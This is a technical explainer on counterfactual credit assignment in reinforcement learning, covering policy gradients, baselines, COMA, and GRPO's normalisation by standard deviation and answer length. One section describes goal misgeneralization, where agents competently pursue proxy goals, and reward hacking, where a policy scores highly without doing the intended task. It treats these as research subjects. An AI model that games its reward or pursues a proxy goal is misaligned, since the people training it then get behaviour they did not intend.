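# How counterfactual credit assignment shapes the goals that reinforcement learners acquire

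## Background: how credit is assigned and what it means to acquire a goal

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, often much later, and a training algorithm makes some of its actions more likely and others less likely. Credit assignment means deciding how much each action contributed to the reward, and so how strongly to reinforce it. Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961. It arises wherever many decisions lead to one result, as in board games, robotics, and language models that write thousands of words before their answer is checked.

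Counterfactual methods assign credit by comparing the reward a program received with an estimate of what it would have received had it acted differently. Researchers mostly value these methods for faster or steadier learning. But credit determines which behaviour is reinforced, so the choice of method might also affect which outcome the trained program pursues. Few experiments have varied the credit method and then measured the goal. Much of the argument for such an effect therefore rests on mathematics and inference from related results.

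### The policy gradient

The learning program is an *agent*. Its *policy*, $\pi$, gives a probability to each action in each situation, or *state*. An *episode* is one run from start to finish: a game, a delivery, an answer to a question. Along the way the agent receives *rewards*, and the *return* from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards from then on,

$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k ,$$

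where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, lets later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The notation follows Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Language models fit the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward often comes once, at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on a 2025 mathematics contest, with a single right-or-wrong mark for the whole output. In one set-up where agents repair software, an episode took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

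Policy-gradient methods turn credit into learning directly. For each action in the episode, the algorithm finds the change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ that would most raise the log-probability of that action. It then moves in that direction by an amount proportional to the action's credit $c_t$:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t c_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Positive credit makes the action more likely, negative credit makes it less likely, and zero credit leaves its probability unchanged. In this basic form, a credit method is a rule for setting the credit $c_t$. REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, credits every action with the return of the whole episode.

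### Advantage, critics and group baselines

Raw returns are a crude measure of credit. If every episode's return is between 90 and 100, REINFORCE makes every action the agent tries more likely, good or bad, and the differences between actions only emerge after averaging over many episodes. The usual remedy is to subtract a reference value, called a *baseline*, from the return before reinforcing.

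A natural reference is the average return from the current state. Write $v^\pi(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy, and $q^\pi(s,a)$ for the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$. The *advantage* is the difference,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s),$$

or how much better the action does than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Nobody knows $v^\pi$ exactly, so many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to predict it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback, works this way. The critic is expensive, though. As DeepSeek's researchers wrote in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), it is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it has to make a good prediction at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last.

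Group baselines do without the critic. The algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the credit of answer $i$ out of $k$ is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$c_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j .$$

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) took this estimator from earlier work and applied it to human-preference training, treating the whole answer as a single action. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's mean reward, including the answer's own, from each answer's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same credit. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its R1 models (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

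A small update shows the arithmetic. Suppose a policy has two possible answers to a question and picks the right one with probability 0.25. Four samples give one right answer (reward 1) and three wrong ones (reward 0). Averaging over the four samples and taking a step of size 1 on the log-odds of the right answer gives:

| Rule for credit | Credit, right answer | Credit, each wrong answer | New probability of the right answer |
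|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
| RLOO | 1 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| Group mean only | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.29 |
| Group mean, divided by standard deviation (GRPO) | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.34 |

All four rules move the policy the same way here. Had all four samples been right, REINFORCE would have given each a credit of 1, and the group rules would have given each 0, since no answer did better than the others. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales credit by a different amount for each question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model.

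### What makes credit counterfactual

An agent stands in front of a closed door and can press a button or wait. The button does nothing. The door opens by itself after ten seconds, which gives the agent a reward of 1. Whenever the agent presses the button, a reward follows, and REINFORCE gives the press full credit. A counterfactual comparison subtracts the reward the agent would have received without pressing, which is also 1, so the press gets no credit.

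On average, REINFORCE does not teach the agent to press the button. Suppose the policy presses with probability 0.8. Each press then raises the log-odds of pressing by 0.2, and each wait lowers them by 0.8 (waiting also earns the reward, so the update reinforces it too). Presses are four times as common as waits, so the average change is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. But each update strengthens whichever action the agent happened to sample, so in a short run the policy may drift a long way towards always pressing. Counterfactual credit removes this drift without changing the average update.

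Pignatelli and colleagues use a similar case to show that credit carries more information than a list of optimal actions. In their example, the first action alone determines the outcome, so every later action belongs to some optimal policy even though none of them affects the reward.

In the study of causation, "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning, distinct from observation and intervention. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a farmer's sprinkler. The season influences both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs, so the slipperiness of the pavement on days when the sprinkler happened to be on partly reflects the season. Turning the sprinkler on by hand removes the season's influence on the sprinkler and reveals the sprinkler's own effect. A counterfactual is about what would have been different on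 a particular day without the sprinkler, given what actually happened that day. The advantage of an action is an interventional quantity, because it averages over all the luck that might follow the action. Some methods called "counterfactual" also average over this luck, while others try to hold the luck of the actual episode fixed.

Zhang makes the comparison precise enough to check. Restore the exact state before the decision, run the real action $a$ in one branch and a reference action $a'$ in another, continue both with the same later policy and the same scoring, and average the difference in reward:

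$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(a) - R(a') \,\big|\, \text{same restored state}\,\big].$$

The meaning of $\Delta$ depends on the reference action. If the reference is "do nothing", $\Delta$ measures the action's effect relative to inaction, whereas if it is a fresh draw from the policy, $\Delta$ becomes the advantage. Resetting the environment and running both branches gives an *executed counterfactual*. Most methods instead estimate the missing branch from a critic, a model or past data. Zhang classes these estimates as proxies until they have been calibrated against real continuations.

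Past data alone can be insufficient for assigning credit. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action, so it takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. The reward is always 1. In one possible world, action 0 would have earned 0 on heads, so action 1 is worth half a point more on average. In another, action 1 would have earned 0 on tails, so it is worth half a point less on average. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no estimator that uses only the visible history, the action and the reward can recover even the sign of the credit, however many episodes it has.

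### What it means to acquire a goal

An *acquired goal* is the outcome that a trained policy competently brings about across situations, including new ones. The term describes the policy's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well, without further tuning. The paper explicitly does not require the policy to represent the goal internally or to desire it.

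By this standard a policy usually fits several goals at once during training, because several descriptions of its behaviour work equally well there. To choose between them, an experimenter separates two things that went together in training and watches which one the policy follows. Shah and colleagues did this with an agent in a simulated 3D world whose reward came from visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner robot knew the order, and the agent earned reward by following it. At test time the experimenters swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, still steering skilfully round obstacles but putting that skill to the wrong use, and its reward became increasingly negative. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skills and got stuck.

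Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the idea a formal version. Call the true goal $R$ and a rival goal $\tilde R$, and let $V$ be the expected return under either. A training situation $\theta$ is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the rival is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

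When a rival goal earns the same reward as the intended one, training provides no signal against a policy that pursues the rival perfectly. For example, suppose a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the same corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" then earn almost the same reward, and only the rare maze with the cheese elsewhere distinguishes them.

In a behavioural test, an agent that cannot reach a goal can look like one that is not pursuing it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a language-model agent in grid worlds chose worse moves when the grid was larger, had more obstacles or placed the target farther away, which is no reason to infer that the agent had a new goal. Shah and colleagues guard against this confusion by requiring that the policy be capable of the intended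 task in the test setting. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) includes capability in its measure, which is 0 when a model scores no better than random action and 1 when it scores as well as it would by fully using its abilities.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a deeper objection, arguing that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. This objection is strongest against claims that a system has goals at all. Comparing two policies in the same situations, chosen so that the candidate goals lead to different outcomes, requires weaker assumptions because it only measures how often each policy brings about each of two named outcomes. But researchers still have to choose the candidate goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues' best-known agent ran past a coin to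 the end of the level, where the coin used to be. They accept that other objectives might explain the behaviour they saw.

### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

Two quite different failures can leave a trained policy pursuing something its designers did not want. Both involve a *proxy*, a feature or outcome that correlates with the intended goal in training but is not identical to it.

In *proxy exploitation*, also called reward hacking, the reward is wrong, and the policy earns a high score without doing the intended task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal criterion from earlier work, under which a reward is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates faults in the scoring rule from bugs in the training environment that let an agent skip the challenge, but notes that the distinction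 is not sharp, because the rules and environment together define the task.

In *goal misgeneralization*, the training reward is correct, but the policy stays competent in new situations while pursuing a proxy. The agent with the coloured spheres is an example, since it never earned a reward for a wrong order.

A practical way to tell a flawed reward from misgeneralization is to score the bad behaviour with the training reward. A high score points to a flawed reward, while a low score points to misgeneralization if the policy still acts skilfully. The check is less clear-cut in rare situations because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, a reward that worked well in ordinary cases may itself be wrong there.

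### Three questions to ask of a credit method

A credit assignment method distributes a given reward over actions. It could still affect the goal a learner acquires in several ways, and the evidence for each looks different.

1. **Does it change the expected update?** Average the policy's change over all the episodes that might have happened. If two methods give different averages, they may be optimising different things, and the policies they favour can differ even with unlimited data. GRPO's reweighting of questions is a change of this sort.

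2. **Does it change only the noise?** In the door example the average stayed at zero and only the wandering went away. Less noise normally means faster learning towards the same objective. It could still matter for goals, because training stops at some point and several policies may score equally well by then. Shah and colleagues note that which of them training finds depends on the learning system's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters. Noisy credit is plausibly one more source of chance, though they did not test that.

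3. **Does it change the data or the situations trained on?** Some methods rewrite stored episodes or restart the agent at chosen points, so the policy learns from different experience. Shah and colleagues offer a clear case of how much experience alone can do. Their agents collected apples in a grid world while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always about, went on gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. One trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. The rules for reward were the same for all three.

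## Counterfactual baselines and the expected policy gradient

Subtracting a baseline changes the credit each action receives, but it leaves the average update the same if the baseline does not depend on the action being credited. Most counterfactual baselines meet this condition, so they do not change what training optimises.

### Why the baseline drops out

Take a state $s$ and a baseline $b(s)$. The baseline's contribution to the expected update is

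$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline is the same for every action, so it factors out of the sum. This leaves the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1. On average, the agent therefore did not learn to press the button from the automatic door's reward.

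The baseline can depend on the state, the whole history, or a random draw independent of the action. It can also be a very poor estimate of the return. Subtracting 1,000 from every return would not change the average update, although the added noise would make learning impractical.

Because the baseline leaves the expected update direction unchanged at every policy, it also leaves the objective unchanged. The best policies and the points where learning can get stuck remain the same, and a flawed reward remains flawed. The guarantee applies to averages over episodes that the current policy generates. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not ensure that any single finite update will improve the policy.

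A valid baseline can therefore change only the noise in the update. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, derive the single number that reduces this noise the most for a given prompt:

$$b^\star = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2 R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]},$$

where $R$ is the reward and $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of everything the agent wrote. This is an average reward that gives more weight to episodes that would move the parameters further. A counterfactual baseline beats having no baseline if it is closer to $b^\star$ than zero is, in a similarly weighted sense. Nothing guarantees that it will be.

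### COMA

The best-known counterfactual baseline comes from *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017), which considers teams of agents that share one reward, act at the same moment and each see only part of the situation. When teammates explore, the shared reward makes an agent's credit vary for reasons unrelated to its own action. The paper's method, COMA, addresses this problem.

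Write $\mathbf{a}$ for the joint action of the team, $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $h^i$ for what agent $i$ has seen and done so far. COMA's credit for agent $i$ is

$$A^i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi^i(a'\mid h^i)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}^{-i},a')\big).$$

The first term is the estimated return of the actions the team took. The second is the average estimated return over all the actions agent $i$ could have taken, weighted by their probability under its policy, with its teammates' actions held fixed.

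Suppose two agents each choose between a good and a bad action with equal probability. Agent 1's good action adds 1 to the team's return and agent 2's adds 10, so the average return is 5.5. Here is agent 1's credit under an ordinary state baseline and under COMA's:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Return | Return minus state average | COMA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 11 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| good | bad | 1 | −4.5 | 0.5 |
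| bad | good | 10 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| bad | bad | 0 | −5.5 | −0.5 |

Both columns average 0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one, so the expected update is the same. But the state baseline often penalizes agent 1 for its teammate's mistakes, which COMA never does.

The invariance proof also applies to COMA because its baseline depends on the state and the teammates' actions, and the agents choose independently given their own histories. Agent 1's choice therefore does not affect the baseline used to evaluate it. Foerster and colleagues show that summing the updates over all agents gives the ordinary policy gradient for the whole team. The method converges to a local optimum under further assumptions, including that the critic has a suitable form and learns faster than the policies.

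COMA estimates $Q$ with a central critic that is needed only during training. The critic takes the global state and the teammates' actions as input and returns one value for each action the agent could take. Each policy receives only its own agent's history. With five agents and ten actions each, the critic has 10 outputs instead of 100,000 (one for each joint action), and a single pass gives every $Q$-value the baseline needs.

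The idea grew out of difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing this difference with a learned critic instead of a model of the environment. COMA also needs no default action, because it takes the alternatives from the agent's own policy.

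### The StarCraft experiments and what came after

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit. All agents received the same reward, which was the damage the team inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus 10 points for each kill. A win added 200 points plus the team's remaining health. The experimenters limited each unit's view to its firing range, which made the task much harder. A hand-written rule (run into range, then concentrate fire on one enemy at a time) won 98% of five-marine battles with a full view and 66% with the restricted one.

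They compared COMA with four reduced versions, running each method 35 times. Two versions gave each agent its own critic, which saw only what the agent saw. A third used a central critic that estimated the value of the state. The fourth, central-QV, kept COMA's central $Q$ critic but subtracted a learned state value in place of the counterfactual baseline. These are the mean win rates at the end of training, in percent:

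| Battle | Own critic, $V$ | Own critic, $Q$ | Central $V$ | Central-QV | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The comparison with central-QV isolates the effect of the baseline. COMA beat central-QV by 4 to 10 points in every battle, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap in all but the wraith battle. Given the same policy and the same $Q$ critic, the two methods have the same expected update, because neither baseline depends on the agent's action. So the gap, if real, must come from noise in the updates and how that noise changes the course of learning. Most of the improvement over independent learning came from the central critic. In the mixed battle, the average COMA team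 still did worse than the hand-written rule.

COMA has not kept its lead. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that COMA beat PPO and roughly matched a newer method, MA-POCA, on standard cooperative tasks, but fell well behind MA-POCA when agents could die or join partway through a task. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), COMA did poorly on every task tested from both versions of a standard StarCraft benchmark. Success on StarCraft may also be a poor guide to other tasks. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared COMA and ten other algorithms on fully cooperative tasks and found that many methods that had led on StarCraft and football benchmarks could do worse than standard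 methods on these tasks.

That last paper cites a possible explanation from earlier work, *relative overgeneralisation*, in which agents settle on a safe but inferior way of working together. Suppose two robots earn 10 if both lift a box, 0 if both wait, and −10 if one lifts alone. While each robot lifts only 20% of the time, a robot averages −6 when it lifts and −2 when it waits. Both therefore learn to wait, which earns them 0 instead of 10.

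If this is what happened to COMA, its baseline was working as designed. The true gradient points towards waiting, and the baseline does not change that gradient, so the agents still learn to wait. In that case, accurate credit for each agent's action, given what its teammates currently do, is not enough to find the best joint behaviour.

### When the reference depends on the action

The proof breaks down once the baseline varies with the action it judges. Meng and colleagues give the general form. If the reference is $B(h,a)$, where $h$ is the history and $a$ the chosen action, the expected update gains an extra term,

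$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t B(h_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big],$$

and nothing forces this term to be zero.

Suppose action A earns 0.6 and action B earns 0.4, but the algorithm judges A against 0.5 and B against 0.1. A's credit is then 0.1 and B's is 0.3. If the policy picks A with probability $p$, the expected change in the log-odds of A is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the difference in credit:

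| Rule for credit | Credit, A | Credit, B | Expected change at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.05 |
| Same reference for both (0.5) | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| A against 0.5, B against 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.05 |

The last rule trains the policy to choose the worse action. More data will not help, because the average update itself favours that action. The algorithm is in effect optimising a different reward, which is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B.

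An engineer could make this mistake while trying to be careful. Suppose an agent searches for documents, and the algorithm compares each query with a slight rewording of itself. A good query gets little credit because its rewordings are also good, while a mediocre query looks valuable if its rewordings happen to fail. The update can be wrong even if each comparison accurately measures the difference between two queries. In Meng and colleagues' minimal counterexample, the two possible actions earn 0 and 1, and the reference always equals the reward of the chosen action, so every credit is zero and the policy learns nothing. Their method prevents this by drawing the alternative using only what came before the decision.

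Baselines need similar care when team members act in turn. COMA can hold teammates' actions fixed because everyone acts at once. If one language model writes a plan and a second reads it before answering, the answer depends on the plan, so a baseline computed from that answer would also depend on the plan, which is the action being evaluated. Li and colleagues avoid this in their two-model team. To evaluate the first model, the Thinker, they sample a new answer from the second, the Solver, which sees only the original question.

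Some action-dependent references are harmless. For example, the mean reward of a group of samples depends on the answer being evaluated, because it includes that answer's reward. But the resulting credits equal the leave-one-out credits multiplied by $(k-1)/k$, where $k$ is the group size. With four samples, every credit is three quarters of its leave-one-out value, so the update is smaller but has the same direction.

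### A biased critic

COMA computes an agent's credit by subtracting a baseline from the critic's estimate for the action the agent took. The proof shows that errors in the baseline average out, but errors in the estimate for the action taken do not.

Write the learned critic as the true value plus an error, $\hat Q(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) + e(s,\mathbf{a})$. The expected update for agent $i$ then contains the extra term

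$$\mathbb{E}\big[e(s,\mathbf{a})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi^i(a^i\mid h^i)\big].$$

If the critic's error is the same for all of the agent's actions, this term is zero. If the error differs between actions, it has the same effect as changing the reward. Suppose the true values of A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, but the critic estimates them as 0.45 and 0.55. With both actions equally likely, the counterfactual baseline is 0.5, so A gets an advantage of −0.05 and B gets +0.05, and the policy learns to prefer B even though the counterfactual formula is correct.

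The effect of a critic's errors depends on how the algorithm uses the critic's predictions. Errors add noise when the algorithm subtracts the prediction from an observed return, but they can change the direction of learning when the critic also stands in for the return, as in COMA.

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) calls the use of the state in place of the agents' histories in COMA's original critic incorrect. The agents choose future actions based on what they have seen, and two different histories can lead to the same state. A value that depends only on the state and the joint action averages over these histories, so it may be wrong for the one that occurred.

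*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how large a critic's errors are in a team of two language models, a Reasoner that writes a plan for a mathematics problem and an Actor that solves it. Everything the Actor reads is in the written record, so the experimenters could execute counterfactuals. They tried four alternative plans at each of 500 decision points and continued each plan four times. They then trained a critic on 400 of those points and tested it on the other 100, using 16 fresh continuations of each plan as the reference.

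The critic's ranking of the plans had an average correlation of 0.29 with the reference ranking. The executed counterfactuals, with four continuations per plan, reached 0.69. Two independent sets of 16 continuations agreed with each other at only 0.73, so 0.69 is close to the highest correlation measurable here. Giving the critic two or four times as much data did not close the gap. The critic was a small network trained on a few hundred decision points, so a stronger one might do much better. Still, this critic was poor at ranking the alternatives at a single decision point, where errors do not cancel.

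Executed counterfactuals avoid the critic's bias if the reset is faithful, but they can be very noisy. Chen and colleagues split the continuations at each decision point into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for the first message in a two-agent chain, but 0.01 for the first message in a ten-agent chain. Most of the drop came from a weaker signal, because the first agent in the long chain merely restated the problem and its wording made almost no difference to the result.

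One way to reduce computation is to predict most credits and run only a random sample of the comparisons to correct the predictions. Meng and colleagues tried this in a small environment where they could calculate the exact credit, and the typical error fell from 0.116 to 0.067.

### Deleting a message measures presence

With language models, a simple counterfactual is to delete an agent's message and see how the rest of the team does without it. This measures the message's value compared with no message, rather than with other messages the agent might have written.

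Let $Q(m)$ be the expected reward after message $m$, $V$ the average over the messages the agent would normally write, and $Q(\varnothing)$ the expected reward with the message deleted. Then

$$Q(m) - Q(\varnothing) = \underbrace{Q(m) - V}_{\text{advantage of this message}} + \underbrace{V - Q(\varnothing)}_{\text{value of the agent's presence}}.$$

The second part does not depend on $m$, so deletion shifts the credit of every message the agent could have written at that point by the same amount.

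Suppose a Reasoner chooses with equal probability between a plan that leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time. The credits depend heavily on how well the Actor does alone:

| Plan | Advantage | Deletion credit, Actor alone succeeds 30% | Deletion credit, Actor alone succeeds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better plan (80%) | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Worse plan (60%) | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

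The better plan leads by 0.2 in every column, so the expected update is the same. But each update strengthens whichever plan the Reasoner wrote, including the worse one, if the Actor is weak, and weakens whichever plan it wrote if the Actor is strong.

This explains why two of the papers seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the reward of the team without the agent introduces no bias, while Chen and colleagues call the same deletion biased and say that more runs will not reduce the bias. Both are right, because the shift biases an estimate of a message's advantage but vanishes from the expected gradient, since it does not depend on the message. It does distort comparisons of credit between agents or between decision points, for instance when someone wants to find the weakest member of a team, because it differs from one to the next.

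Deletion also gives the later agents an input they would not normally see, so part of the measured "value of presence" may be the harm caused by an incomplete prompt. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the message with a neutral placeholder and found no detectable difference between the two methods.

They measured the shift at one decision point for each of 150 mathematics questions given to a three-agent team. The largest shifts should occur where the message strongly affected the final answer and the alternatives differed in value. At the 52 points that met both conditions, the shift averaged only +0.02, but its average absolute value was 0.20. Deleting the message hurt the team on some questions and helped it on others. The estimates with the message present are based on 16 runs per question, so sampling error must account for part of that spread.

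Li and colleagues rescale the difference and pass it through a tanh function, which flattens large values, before using it in the update. After these steps, a shift that would cancel in a plain subtraction may not cancel.

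## How baselines, clipping and normalisation change learning in practice

Two credit rules with the same expected update can still produce different policies, because a real learner takes finite steps based on small samples. Each step changes the policy, which then generates the next sample. If a few unlucky episodes make the learner choose a good action less often, it then collects less of the evidence that could correct the error.

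### How a baseline can make a learner commit too early

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) separated this effect from ordinary noise by comparing baselines whose updates have the same average and variance. Their simplest task is a *bandit*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, or arms, and receives a reward straight away. They trained the agent with *natural policy gradient*, a variant that in this setting divides the credit by the probability of the chosen arm, so a rare choice produces a large update.

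Suppose the better arm pays 1, the worse arm pays 0, and the policy picks the better one with probability $p$. With baseline $b$ and step size $\alpha$, the log-odds of the better arm change by

$$\Delta = \begin{cases}\alpha\,(1-b)/p & \text{after choosing the better arm,}\\[2pt] \alpha\, b/(1-p) & \text{after choosing the worse arm.}\end{cases}$$

Weighting the two cases by $p$ and $1-p$ gives an average of $\alpha$ for any baseline. The individual updates are another matter. At $p = 0.5$, in units of $\alpha$, they are:

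| Baseline | After the better arm | After the worse arm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | +4 | +1 |

Baselines of −1 and 2 produce equally noisy updates, since each update is 3 away from the average, but they affect the learner's choices differently. With a baseline of −1, both arms get positive credit, so the learner becomes more likely to repeat whichever choice it just made. With a baseline of 2, both get negative credit, so the learner becomes less likely to repeat its latest choice and keeps trying the other arm. Chung and colleagues call the first behaviour *committal* and the second *non-committal*.

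A committal learner can get permanently stuck on the worse arm. With a step size of 0.5 and a baseline of −1, the learner has a 28% chance of picking the worse arm four times in a row, which cuts the probability of the better arm from 50% to under 6%. Every further pull of the worse arm makes the next one more likely, and the chance that the learner never pulls the better arm is about 24%. In simulations with this baseline, Chung and colleagues tested three increasing step sizes and found that 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, respectively, ended on the worse arm.

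The baseline that minimises the variance of the updates does not always lead to the best final policy. One experiment used a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started from a policy that chose the best arm less than 1% of the time. With the minimum-variance baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the arm with reward 0.7. Raising that baseline by 0.5 made the updates noisier, but every run reached the best arm. The minimum-variance baseline can fall below 0.7, in which case the second-best arm receives positive credit and the learner commits to it. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 raises the probability of the best arm after every pull.

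The same pattern appeared in a grid world with four rooms, where an agent could reach goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in adjacent rooms or a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Low baselines made the policy deterministic sooner and tended to leave it stuck. With the lowest baseline, the agent reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines earned more reward, although they did not fully converge to the best policy either.

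The problem arises partly from natural policy gradient, whose updates grow as an action becomes rare. For the ordinary policy gradient on two arms, Chung and colleagues prove eventual convergence to the better arm, but in practice a negative baseline could still keep the learner near the worse arm for a long time. Sampling from a separate policy that keeps trying every arm, and correcting the updates for the difference between the two policies, prevents the learner from getting stuck on a worse arm with any bounded baseline.

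*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient converges to the best policy with probability 1 if the baseline is the policy's average reward, as it often is in practice. Without a baseline, it can settle on a worse action even when the learner observes the exact mean reward of each action it tries. The variance of the updates is unbounded in both cases, so noise reduction cannot explain the difference. Instead, the baseline changes how strongly each update shifts the policy. Once one action dominates, the average reward is close to that action's own reward, so its credit shrinks towards zero and repeating it barely raises its probability. The other actions therefore never become so rare that the learner stops trying them.

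The proof assumes a separate parameter for each action, an exact baseline and a suitable step size, none of which holds for a language model. It still supports using a baseline that tracks the policy's current average, which COMA and group baselines estimate.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Training a language model usually involves more than subtracting a baseline. GRPO, for example, also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, so it changes the average update as well as the noise.

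*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses the example of a group of eight answers split seven to one. If seven are right, subtracting the mean gives each right answer a credit of 0.125 and the wrong one −0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.33, then triples both figures. In a group split four to four, dividing by the standard deviation only doubles them.

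For large groups, this amounts to a different objective. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the algorithm then maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the success rate $p$. Suppose one policy solves each of two questions 80% of the time, while another always solves one and solves the other 58% of the time. The first gets more answers right on average (1.60 per pair, against 1.58), but the second scores higher on the new objective, summed over both questions (4.87 against 4.43).

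For each question, the transformed score still rises with $p$, so training still favours right answers over wrong ones. The distortion matters only when improving on some questions makes the model less accurate on others.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each answer. Liu and colleagues show that this favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are right. If a wrong answer has a credit of −1, each token receives −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer, so the longer answer gets a weaker push downwards per token. The same averaging gives a short right answer a stronger push upwards per token than a long one.

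Baselines no longer cancel after this division. The credit of answer $o$, with length $|o|$ and baseline $b$, becomes

$$\frac{R(o)-b}{|o|} = \frac{R(o)}{|o|} - \frac{b}{|o|},$$

and the last term depends on the answer under evaluation. With $b = 0.5$, the effective rewards are:

| Answer | Effective reward |
|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.005 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.0005 |
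| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.005 |

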